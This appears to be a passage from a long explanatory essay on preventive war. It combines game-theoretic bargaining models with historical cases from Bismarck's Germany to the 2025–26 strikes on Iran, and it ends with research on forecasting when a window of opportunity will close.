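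The second premise can hold even if the rival isn't planning an attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A stronger state can demand more, and its leaders will be tempted to do so whatever they intend today. This makes the premise more plausible, because it doesn't depend on knowing the rival's current intentions. But it may also make the threat smaller, since a worse peace can range from more expensive oil to the break-up of the country. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. Levy expects a declining state to be more willing to attack if it already has a long rivalry or a territorial dispute with the rising one.

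People who argue that war later would be worse often add that war is inevitable. If it were, the state would only have to choose the better date. Levy assumes that leaders who say "inevitable" mean "very likely", in which case the state must also consider the chance of avoiding war altogether. Suppose a state would lose 100 units from war now, 200 from war later, and 50 from a later peace on worse terms. Attacking now is better only if the chance of a later war is above one in three. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, because it makes certain a disaster that might never have come.

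Leaders may misjudge this comparison in either direction. They have to answer for a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, so they have a reason to wait too long. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and a leader who sees decline that way may find war more attractive than it should be.

Even a successful attack may not stop the shift in power. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, the attacker has run the risk of war and will soon face the same problem again. Levy also points out that the argument suits only some states. A weak state would probably lose, and one with an enormous lead has no immediate reason to worry.

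The usual ways to offset a rival's growth are allies, more weapons and economic recovery. Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to depend on allies for long, because alliances change with domestic politics and do nothing about the source of that growth. All three take time, so they are more useful against a slow shift in power than a sudden one.

A counterweight can also deter a rival but be too expensive to maintain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this expense could lead to war even if power were not shifting. Suppose war would permanently destroy 10% of two states' combined resources, while deterring each other takes 15% of them every year. If both states are patient and the winner could disarm afterward, at least one of them would rather fight. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States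 to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### A promise the rising state cannot keep

An agreement ought to be better than war, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Fearon asks why the rising state doesn't offer enough to make an attack pointless.

Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both prizes, while the winner of a war next year takes only the second. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, whichever year it is, and both care about next year as much as this one. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning now and a 30% chance next year.

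If the declining state attacks now, it can expect a payoff of 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year, fighting would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, so the rising state can offer it 0.2 and keep the rest. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so the declining state attacks.

Yet a deal could leave both sides better off than war. War now would give the rising state an expected 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it instead gave up all of this year's prize and 60% of next year's, it would have 0.4 and the declining state would have 1.6.

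But the rising state would have no reason to keep this bargain. Once it was stronger, it could offer 0.2 instead of the promised 0.6, and its rival would do no better by fighting. No authority above the two states can enforce the promise, so the declining state has no reason to believe it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when each side knows the other's strength and intentions perfectly.

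For winning chances of p1 now and p2 later, and a war cost of c, attacking is worth 2·p1 − c and waiting is worth at most 1 + p2 − c. The cost cancels, so the declining state fights now if

2·p1 − 1 > p2.

When the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the left side is 0.6 and the state fights. If its chance falls only to 0.7, it does not fight. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving up nine-tenths of this year's prize, because the declining state can count on another 0.6 next year. Under this rule, a state with no more than an even chance of winning now should never attack, however far its chance is about to fall.

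The cost of war cancels because the example follows Fearon and lets the rising state make the final offer, so that state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and can claim whatever its rival could not win by fighting. With the numbers above, that is 1 − (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.4 next year. Waiting is then worth 1.4, still less than the 1.5 from attacking. But if war cost each side 0.2, waiting would be worth 1.5 and attacking 1.4, so the two could keep the peace.

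Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the same shift is spread over many years, the rising state may be able to offer enough each year to prevent an attack.

The rising state can also give up some of the sources of its new strength, such as territory. In the example, it would need to hand over enough to keep its rival's chance of winning next year at 60% or more. This can work where a promise fails, because the rival's future strength no longer depends on anyone keeping their word. In an old practice of European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets the practice in this way.

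It is unclear how often this problem alone causes wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, and Fearon also expects it to cause wars mostly in combination with other factors.

### Attacking a rival that is not arming

The discussion so far has taken the fall in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, and the state can decide not to invest.

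If everyone can see that decision, the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop the shift. In the two-year example, a rival that starts arming provokes an attack and can expect 0.3. If it doesn't arm, its opponent's chance of winning stays at 80%, and the rival can expect 0.5 from a peaceful division. The rival therefore has no reason to arm, and its opponent has no reason to attack.

A rival that can arm in secret may hope to finish before anyone notices. Suppose its opponent believes the rival is arming with probability q. Waiting is worth at most 1.7 if the rival is not arming and 1.2 if it is, so it is worth at most 1.7 − 0.5q on average. Attacking is worth 1.5, so attacking is better once q is above 40%. At q = 45%, the opponent should therefore attack even though it believes the rival is probably not arming.

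The rival can't solve this by denying that it is arming, because it would say the same if it were. Inspectors could solve it, since reliable observation removes both the temptation to arm in secret and the reason to attack on suspicion. Inspection would help less if the shift in power came from economic growth, because a country is unlikely to stop growing to reassure a neighbour.

Below 40%, the same calculation favours waiting. A vague suspicion that the feared shift will happen does not justify war, even though certainty would.

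### When victory makes more enemies

Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, argues that real victories are less final than those in these examples, where the winner keeps both prizes. The defeated state may rearm and seek revenge, and other states may decide that the attacker threatens them too. A state can therefore win a preventive war and be less safe afterwards, which is the paradox of the title.

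German leaders argued for years about whether to attack a rival before it grew stronger. In 1875 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, pressed for a war against France. He argued that France would be ready for a war of revenge within two years, and that another 100,000 Germans would die if Germany fought it then. In 1887 he and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, called for a war against Russia.

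Bismarck agreed that Germany was losing its lead and that its neighbours might attack one day, and he didn't dispute that it could win an immediate war. He objected on political grounds, arguing that other powers tolerated a strong Germany because it had kept the peace since unification in 1871, and that an attack would unite them against it. After beating Russia, Germany would be stuck between two resentful neighbours, both able to recover.

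Events in 1875 gave some support to Bismarck's caution. Talk of a German attack was enough to lead Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany. Disraeli's response is better evidence than Bismarck's memoirs, in which Bismarck had good reason to make his caution look wise.

Waldersee's answer was that Germany would be safe only after a great war that permanently crippled France or Russia. Silverstone accepts that completely destroying the enemy would avoid the paradox, but few wars achieve that. In 1888 the future Kaiser Wilhelm II complained that he would have to face the consequences of Bismarck's delay. Germany did fight France and Russia together in 1914, but nobody can know whether an attack in 1887 would have prevented that war or started it sooner.

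We can add the paradox to the two-year example by supposing that the winner of a war now might lose next year's prize because the loser recovers or other states step in. The attack is then worth 0.8 × (1 + r) − 0.1, where r is the chance that the victory lasts. Since waiting is worth at most 1.2, attacking is better only if r is above 62.5%. Even a fall from 80% to 30% would not justify a war whose victory had only an even chance of lasting.

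The paradox matters less if the rival is already as hostile as it could be, other countries would stay out, and the strike would destroy something hard to replace. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites would set the programme back by only a year or two. In a 2007 memorandum to President Bush, he warned that an attack would also "guarantee" that Iran developed nuclear weapons.

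If an attack would backfire, the threat of one is also less believable. This weakens Debs and Monteiro's reason for expecting peace when arming is visible, because a rival that doubts the threat may arm openly. Silverstone acknowledges that discussing the paradox in public could weaken a useful deterrent, but thinks ignoring the danger would be worse.

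## Leaders who acted and leaders who waited

Bismarck refused his generals a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887. Moltke had feared 1877, but that year passed without a French attack. Silverstone reports that in March 1888 Friedrich von Holstein, an official in the foreign ministry, wrote in his diary that the generals thought 1889 would be an especially bad year. Nobody attacked Germany that year either. Bismarck died in 1898, and by the summer of 1914 the army feared a new date, 1917.

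### Germany in July 1914

Russia was due to finish a large rearmament programme in 1917. It would add about 40% to the peacetime army, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border much faster. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which could work only if Russia mobilised slowly. According to Levy, German military leaders expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

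Several documents show how much this worried them. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff and the nephew and namesake of the Moltke who had argued with Bismarck, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In the spring of 1914 he urged Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, to bring about an early war. We know of that conversation from Jagow's later account, and after the war Jagow had good reason to blame the army. His letter of 18 July 1914 to the German ambassador in London is better evidence. He wrote that Russia was not ready to fight, but would crush Germany by sheer numbers in a few years. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came.

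War was already close. A Bosnian Serb had killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and Germany had promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia. German leaders still had alternatives. Britain proposed a conference of ambassadors, but Germany turned it down. On 28 July the Kaiser himself suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and stop there, but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, passed on a weakened version of the idea.

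Historians still disagree about what drove these choices. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted the war. Levy, following him, says they meant to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Bethmann later told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that in a certain sense the war had been preventive. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among several governments and thinks German leaders expected Russia to stay out because it was not ready. If Clark is right, Germany was willing to risk a war because Russia had not finished rearming, but it was not eager to fight.

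The window also fails to explain why Germany waited until 1914. Its chances were much better in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war with Japan and faced a revolution at home, yet Germany stayed at peace. Jack Snyder also finds in *Better Now Than Later* (2014) that all the continental great powers thought it better to fight in 1914 than later, though they can't all have been right.

Germany lost the war, and about two million of its soldiers died. Russia's army collapsed in 1917 under the strain of the war, so nobody knows how strong Russia would have been by then if it had stayed at peace.

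### Japan in 1941

Japan's deadline in 1941 came from a rival government. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japan's assets, which soon stopped American oil sales to Japan, and Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies took similar steps. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. On 31 July, Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the reserves would last two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war.

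The navy also worried about ships. The United States had begun an enormous building programme, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944.

On 1 November ministers and commanders met for about 17 hours to compare three options. Japan could endure the embargo without fighting, decide on war at once, or prepare for war while it continued to negotiate. Nobutaka Ike translated the notes in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The finance minister, Kaya Okinori, doubted that the United States would attack if Japan waited, and asked when Japan could fight and win. "Now!" Nagano answered. "The time for war will not come later!" The ministers and commanders chose to prepare and negotiate, but gave the diplomats only until midnight on 30 November. Japan then offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. The United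 States asked it to leave China and all of Indochina, and on 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Nagano did not mean that Japan would probably win. He had told the emperor in July that he was not sure of victory, and in August a government institute presented a simulation in which Japan lost. In the previous section's two-year example, a state with no more than an even chance of winning should never attack. Levy notes that weak states rarely start preventive wars and calls Japan an important exception.

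The example assumes that the rising state will give up a great deal today to keep the peace, but the United States was tightening its pressure on Japan. Japanese leaders therefore saw waiting as a certain loss, and people often gamble to avoid certain losses. On 29 November, Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral and former prime minister, warned that Japan might ruin itself at once by trying to avoid a slow decline.

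Dale Copeland, whose work Levy draws on, thinks that trade restrictions drove Japan's leaders to war by leading them to expect decline. Eri Hotta puts less weight on the oil. In *Japan 1941* (2013), she describes leaders who privately doubted that they could win but would not take responsibility for backing down. The army had been fighting in China since 1937 and refused to leave. The United States could have resumed oil sales at any time, and probably would have if Japan had withdrawn from China, so the oil deadline was fixed only because Japan's leaders had ruled out withdrawal.

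Japan captured the oil fields of the East Indies within months. American submarines then sank so many tankers that hardly any oil was reaching Japan by 1945. Japan's leaders had also counted on Germany to defeat the Soviet Union. On 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor, the Red Army began a counter-offensive outside Moscow. If they had waited a few more weeks, Japan's leaders would have learned that a German victory was far from certain, though we can't know whether that would have changed their minds.

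### Iraq in 2003

Useful evidence about Iraq's weapons arrived while leaders were still deciding whether to invade. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, and perhaps within a year if it could buy the uranium or plutonium abroad. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said that his inspectors needed months more.

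The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. According to a Hoover Institution survey of preventive wars, American intelligence later concluded that Saddam Hussein's weapons programme had not survived 1991, though he had hoped to rebuild it.

A few more months of inspections would have been well worthwhile. Even by the intelligence agencies' estimate, Iraq was unlikely to build a bomb in that time, and the inspectors were already reducing the doubt about its weapons. Some of the hurry came from the American military schedule, since troops were already in the Gulf and summer heat was coming. Supporters of the war could reply that Iraq had let the inspectors in only because those troops were there, and that inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

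The government could also have relied on deterrence to deal with an armed Iraq. Just before the invasion, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Striking First* (2003) that deterrence had worked on Saddam, who held back his chemical weapons during the 1991 war after the United States threatened dire consequences if he used them.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants then known to be working, according to The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a nuclear weapon. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it could have one within a year, or even within months.

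Part of this case was strong. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Enriching it to the roughly 90% needed for weapons would take little further work and yield enough for ten bombs. No other country had enriched uranium to 60% without going on to build nuclear weapons.

But having the material is different from building a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* that the agency and Western governments say Iran had an organised programme until 2003. Israel also had an alternative to bombing, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after it struck. President Donald Trump pointed out that Israel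 struck on day 61, after the 60 days he had given the talks, but nothing about uranium enrichment made that deadline important.

Netanyahu had warned of an Iranian bomb for decades. In 1992 he thought it was three to five years away. In 2012 he told the United Nations that by the next summer Iran might be only months or weeks from having enough enriched uranium. Both dates passed without a bomb, but this doesn't show that he had imagined the danger, because governments were acting to slow Iran's program. A computer virus from the United States and Israel destroyed thousands of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says the virus set enrichment back by several years. A 2015 agreement then limited Iran's enrichment, until Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The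 failed predictions are partly evidence that measures short of war could keep the window open.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and leaders again claimed that time was running out. Trump spoke of "imminent threats". The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reports that his negotiator, Steve Witkoff, had just said Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material. Independent experts rejected this. Iran said it was not enriching any uranium because the earlier strikes had hit its plants. The United States and Iran had just held their third round of talks in Geneva. Iran's president offered "any kind of verification", though his government had been restricting inspectors since the previous June.

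The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* says the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges, along with its only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. But it describes the highly enriched uranium as largely intact and trapped under the bombed site at Isfahan. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA believed that a little over 200 kg was in the tunnels there, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

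Before June 2025, inspectors could visit every nuclear site that Iran had declared, but they have not returned to the bombed ones since. The attacks damaged the programme but also made it much harder to observe, which raises the risk of another attack based on suspicion. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a weapon while inspectors have been away, but the IAEA cannot rule it out.

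Bismarck and Gates warned that an attack could make an enemy more determined, and there are some signs of this in Iran. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* describes hardliners openly calling for a bomb after the strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The government has not adopted that policy. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*.

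Diplomacy has so far failed to end the war. The Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would suspend sanctions. Fighting resumed 15 days later, according to Araghchi in Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. In Cyprus Mail's *Iran wants diplomacy to end war, US says terms unacceptable* (2026), he insists that the uranium stay in Iran but thinks a fair solution is possible.

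In early December the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran said it would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until the United States met seven conditions. According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. They would be the third campaign in about 18 months.

### When the feared date arrives

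Once a war starts, nobody can find out what the rival would otherwise have done, but if leaders wait, historians can compare the forecast with events after the forecast date has passed.

| Who waited | What some advisers feared | Expected by | Did the rival become that strong? | Did it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1875 | France would be ready for a war of revenge | 1877 | Its army recovered | No |
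| Germany, 1887–88 | Russia would finish its preparations | 1889 | Yes, over several years | No |
| United States, 1950 | The Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs | 1954 | Yes, about a year late | No |
| Britain and France, 1936 | Germany would rearm | No agreed date | Yes | Yes, from 1939 |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea would make a dozen bombs a year | 1996 or 1997 | Not by then | No |

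The argument for preventive war is that a rival will grow stronger and then start a war. In these well-known cases, which are not a fair sample, the advisers were usually right that the rival would grow stronger but usually wrong that it would then start a war.

North Korea shows that waiting can have a bad result. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, urged President Clinton to bomb its nuclear facilities. Clinton instead chose an agreement that froze plutonium production. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. It now has dozens of warheads, by most outside estimates, so the danger Perry described was real, though he was wrong about when it would arrive.

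### The American debate over the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built them, argued that if America were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make its own. Calls for an attack grew louder after the first Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. *Striking First* names Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson among those who promoted an attack in the early 1950s.

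Their best evidence was in NSC-68, a secret report that officials led by Paul Nitze wrote for President Truman in April 1950. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, enough for a surprise attack to do critical damage to the United States. Planners came to call 1954 the year of greatest danger.

Nitze and his colleagues compared four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing from commitments abroad, starting a war, and quickly building up American and allied strength. They accepted that the window was closing, and even put a date on it, but they rejected war, partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. They also thought an attack would not achieve what its supporters wanted. Bombing would hurt the Soviet Union badly but would not make it surrender, and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

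Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, and the air force suspended Anderson. In 1954, during Eisenhower's presidency, a military study group raised the possibility of deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union grew stronger. Eisenhower refused, and by the end of that year official policy ruled out preventive war.

Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 bombs in 1954 and 200 in 1955, so NSC-68 was nearly right about the number. But Stalin died in March 1953, and the attack never came. Betts concludes that the peaceful end of the Cold War showed that waiting was wise. He makes a similar point about China, whose nuclear facilities some American officials considered destroying in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, China was a tacit American ally against the Soviet Union.

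That conclusion depends partly on luck. Betts himself says the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have turned out as badly as the First World War, or worse. If it had, many survivors would have wished that Truman had listened to Anderson, even though Truman's reasons in 1950 would have been no worse. The United States also built up its military while it waited, which was the fourth course in NSC-68. It more than tripled its military spending in three years and stationed more troops in Europe.

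### Britain and France in 1936

In March 1936 Hitler sent a fairly small force into the Rhineland, a part of Germany where the Treaty of Versailles forbade German troops. People who think waiting can be disastrous usually cite this example, and Betts calls it the best imaginable case for preventive war. If France had driven the Germans out while they were weak, Europe might have avoided the Second World War.

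In the Carnegie Council discussion, Silverstone says that the French government was willing to use force if Britain gave at least political support, and that Britain refused. The historian Stephen Schuker doubts that France ever meant to fight. He argues that its leaders expected Britain to refuse and hoped to get a firmer promise of British protection in return. French commanders also overestimated the German force.

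Silverstone found from the documents that British leaders feared that an attack on Germany would guarantee another great war. They did not yet know what Hitler would do, and few people thought war with him was inevitable. Silverstone's interviewer, Malia Du Mont, suggested a simpler reason, that Britain was further away from Germany and had less to fear. Silverstone accepted that geography helps explain why the French were more tempted to act.

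Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy offer another explanation in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008). They argue that British leaders understood the danger but believed Germany's lead would be temporary. Britain had started to rearm late, and its leaders expected to be in a stronger position in a few years. On this reading, they thought their own window was opening, so it made sense to postpone a fight.

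Buying time helps only if you gain more from it than your rival does. Britain used the late 1930s to build radar stations and modern fighter aircraft. Over the same years, Germany expanded its army and air force and took over Czechoslovakia, including its arms factories, in 1938 and 1939. Historians still argue about which country gained more.

Betts points out that even if success in 1936 had brought down the Nazi government, Germany would still have been too strong for its neighbours and would still have had its grievances. Most people who call the decision to wait a mistake judge it by what happened between 1939 and 1945, which nobody had fully foreseen. The mistake leaders could have avoided at the time was underestimating the long-term threat.

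### How often leaders use a window

We can't judge from a few famous cases how often a closing window leads to war. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) concludes that they rarely do. He was writing when many Americans feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American missiles on the ground. Van Evera takes windows more seriously as a cause of war, and his examples in *Causes of War* (1999) include Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

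They could both be right. Suppose that 100 windows open in a century, leaders go to war in six of them, and four other wars occur. A study of the wars would find a window behind 60% of them, even though a study of the windows would find that 94% closed peacefully. A leader deciding whether to act before a window closes needs the second figure.

But the second figure is very hard to obtain. A war produces records and official inquiries, whereas a leader who notices a chance to attack and lets it pass may leave no record. We know about the refusals of 1887 and 1994 because powerful people argued for war and somebody wrote it down. The known cases of restraint are therefore mostly cases where war nearly happened, and any count of them will make windows look more dangerous than they usually are.

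Jonathan Renshon looked at refusals as well as attacks in *Why Leaders Choose War* (2006), which compares five decisions, including the American one not to attack the Soviet Union. He identifies six factors that push leaders towards prevention:

- their country's power is declining relative to the rival's;
- they deeply distrust the rival;
- they believe that a serious conflict is inevitable;
- they believe that they have only a short time to act;
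- the situation favours whoever attacks;
- they think in black and white.

Most of these six are beliefs or habits of mind, which helps explain why Bismarck and his generals agreed about the shift in power but disagreed about war. Five cases are too few to show which of the six matters most, and Levy notes that a leader's outlook and willingness to take risks are hard to measure even in one case.

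Statistical studies can cover many more cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers attacks that governments made or seriously considered against other countries' nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. Governments were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies differed widely. Including attacks that governments only considered reduces the selection problem, though the study still misses considered attacks that nobody recorded.

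Statistical studies of war usually measure power by the size of armies, populations and economies. Levy points out that these measures miss sudden jumps in strength, which are often what leaders fear. A weak result in such a study may therefore mean only that the researchers measured the wrong kind of power.

It is also hard to count how often preventive attacks succeed, because the answer depends on how long after the victory you look. Silverstone looked at cases across 2,500 years and found only two attackers that escaped further hostility and violence. Rome did so by destroying Carthage completely. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site in 2007 and then offered to keep quiet about it, so that Syria could avoid public humiliation. The Hoover Institution survey uses a looser standard. It counts Sparta's war against Athens as a success, although the war lasted 27 years and eventually led to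 the collapse of the Spartan regime.

Even a single air raid can be hard to judge. Many people consider Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor a good preventive attack, but Betts doubts it, since Iraq was able to enrich uranium within a decade. He could not tell whether the raid had slowed the weapons programme or spurred it on. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

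The strikes on Iran raise the same problem. Iran had no known bomb in December 2026. People who believe it was about to build one in June 2025 will credit the strikes, while those who believe it wasn't will think the strikes achieved nothing and ended the inspectors' access.

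## How well people forecast when a window will close

German generals feared the year 1917, and American planners feared 1954. Naming such a year is a forecast that others can score once the year has passed. Few leaders state their deadlines precisely enough to be scored, but researchers have tested similar forecasts by students, volunteers and experts.

### Turning a date into a closing rate

An expert who says that a window will close in three years probably means that it has an even chance of closing within that time, since hardly anyone believes that it will certainly stay open until then and certainly be shut the day after. If the risk is steady, the closing rate λ solves 1 − e^(−3λ) = 0.5, so it is 0.23 a year. The window then has a 21% chance of closing in the first year and a 25% chance of still being open after six years.

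A single date also leaves out the chance that the window will never close, or that it has closed already. Suppose the satellite team thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator has already sold its place and a 30% chance that no other customer wants it. In the remaining 60% of cases, buyers turn up at an average rate of 0.5 a month. The chance that the team loses the place during a month of tests is then 60% × 39%, or about 24%. If the place has already gone, the team can't launch on Friday either, so it should set those cases aside. In the other 90% of cases, the chance of losing the place is 26%, well below the 44% at which testing stops being worthwhile.

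We can score a forecast of when a window will close with the continuous ranked probability score, which Hoga and Lehmann (2026) use in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. For each date, we take the difference between the chance the forecaster gave that the window would be shut by then and what happened (1 if it was shut, 0 if it was open), then square the differences and add them up. A forecaster who names one date loses a point for every year of error. One who spreads the chance evenly over ten years loses 1.2 points if the window closes after three years and 1.7 if it closes after eight. Someone who named year three would lose nothing if the window closed then and five points if it closed after eight years.

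### Three months or six

In a series of tournaments paid for by American intelligence agencies, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political events. Each year the organisers put the best of them in teams of "superforecasters". According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, even though one might have expected them to fall back towards the average.

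Superforecasters adjusted their estimates for the length of the time window more than ordinary forecasters did in a test that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015). Researchers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters said 15% and 24%.

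If the risk stays constant, a 40% chance over three months becomes 64% over six. The ordinary forecasters' answers are consistent only if the danger to Assad would almost vanish after the third month. The superforecasters' answers are much closer to a constant risk, which would raise their 15% over three months to 28% over six.

The ordinary answers imply a closing rate of 0.17 a month when the question is about three months and 0.09 when it is about six, so the period asked about greatly affects how urgent a decision seems. A leader who asks whether a rival might be ready "by the summer" may therefore hear a more alarming answer than one who asks about the next few years, even if their advisers are equally well informed.

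### How late people finish their own work

To decide whether to wait, people also have to forecast how long their preparations will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The last column of the table covers all 37 students, and the other columns cover only the 33 who had finished by the time the researchers stopped keeping records.

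| Students' forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The students' estimates were still informative, since those who predicted a later date usually finished later.

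In a second study, students were 74% sure on average that they would finish a piece of coursework by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Those with an outside deadline expected to finish a week early but finished about two days early on average, and 81% met the deadline. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about possible problems and 7% about past projects. Buehler and colleagues then found that the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction.

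*Backward planning* reports that later researchers found the same bias in many personal and work-related tasks. The bias isn't universal, though. Thomas found in a thesis that people estimated a task's length more accurately if they had already done all or much of it, which suggests that they do use past experience when it is similar enough to the current task.

Such an error can reverse the satellite team's decision. If the chance of losing the place is 30% a month, testing for a month is worth 63 and launching on Friday is worth 50. But if the tests overrun by as much as the theses did, they will take about seven weeks, which raises the chance of losing the place to 44% and removes the advantage of testing.

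Rivals are prone to the planning fallacy too, so their projects will probably run late. Outsiders can allow for this, and the people who observed the students tended to overestimate how long they would take. But those observers were watching ordinary classmates, whereas a government that fears an enemy may have little idea what the enemy has done so far.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and several physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would have an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs might fall on America in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. That summer, German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Germany continued only a small research programme.

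In November 1944, Allied investigators led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany had no bomb and had not even built a working reactor. This removed the main reason for the Manhattan Project's haste, but the project did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. General Groves pressed for a first test in time for the Allied conference at Potsdam, and it took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened.

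There were new reasons to hurry, because the war with Japan was still killing people every day and the United States planned to invade in November. Those reasons might have justified the same speed, but that case had to be made separately, and few of the scientists reopened the question. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because it might save American lives in Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

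Starting the project was still a defensible decision. Nobody outside Germany knew how far the Germans had got, and even a modest chance of Hitler having the only atomic bombs justified a great effort to prevent it. A forecast that proves false may have been reasonable at the time, but a decision based on it should be reconsidered when the evidence changes, especially if thousands of people have been working towards a date.

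### The missile gap

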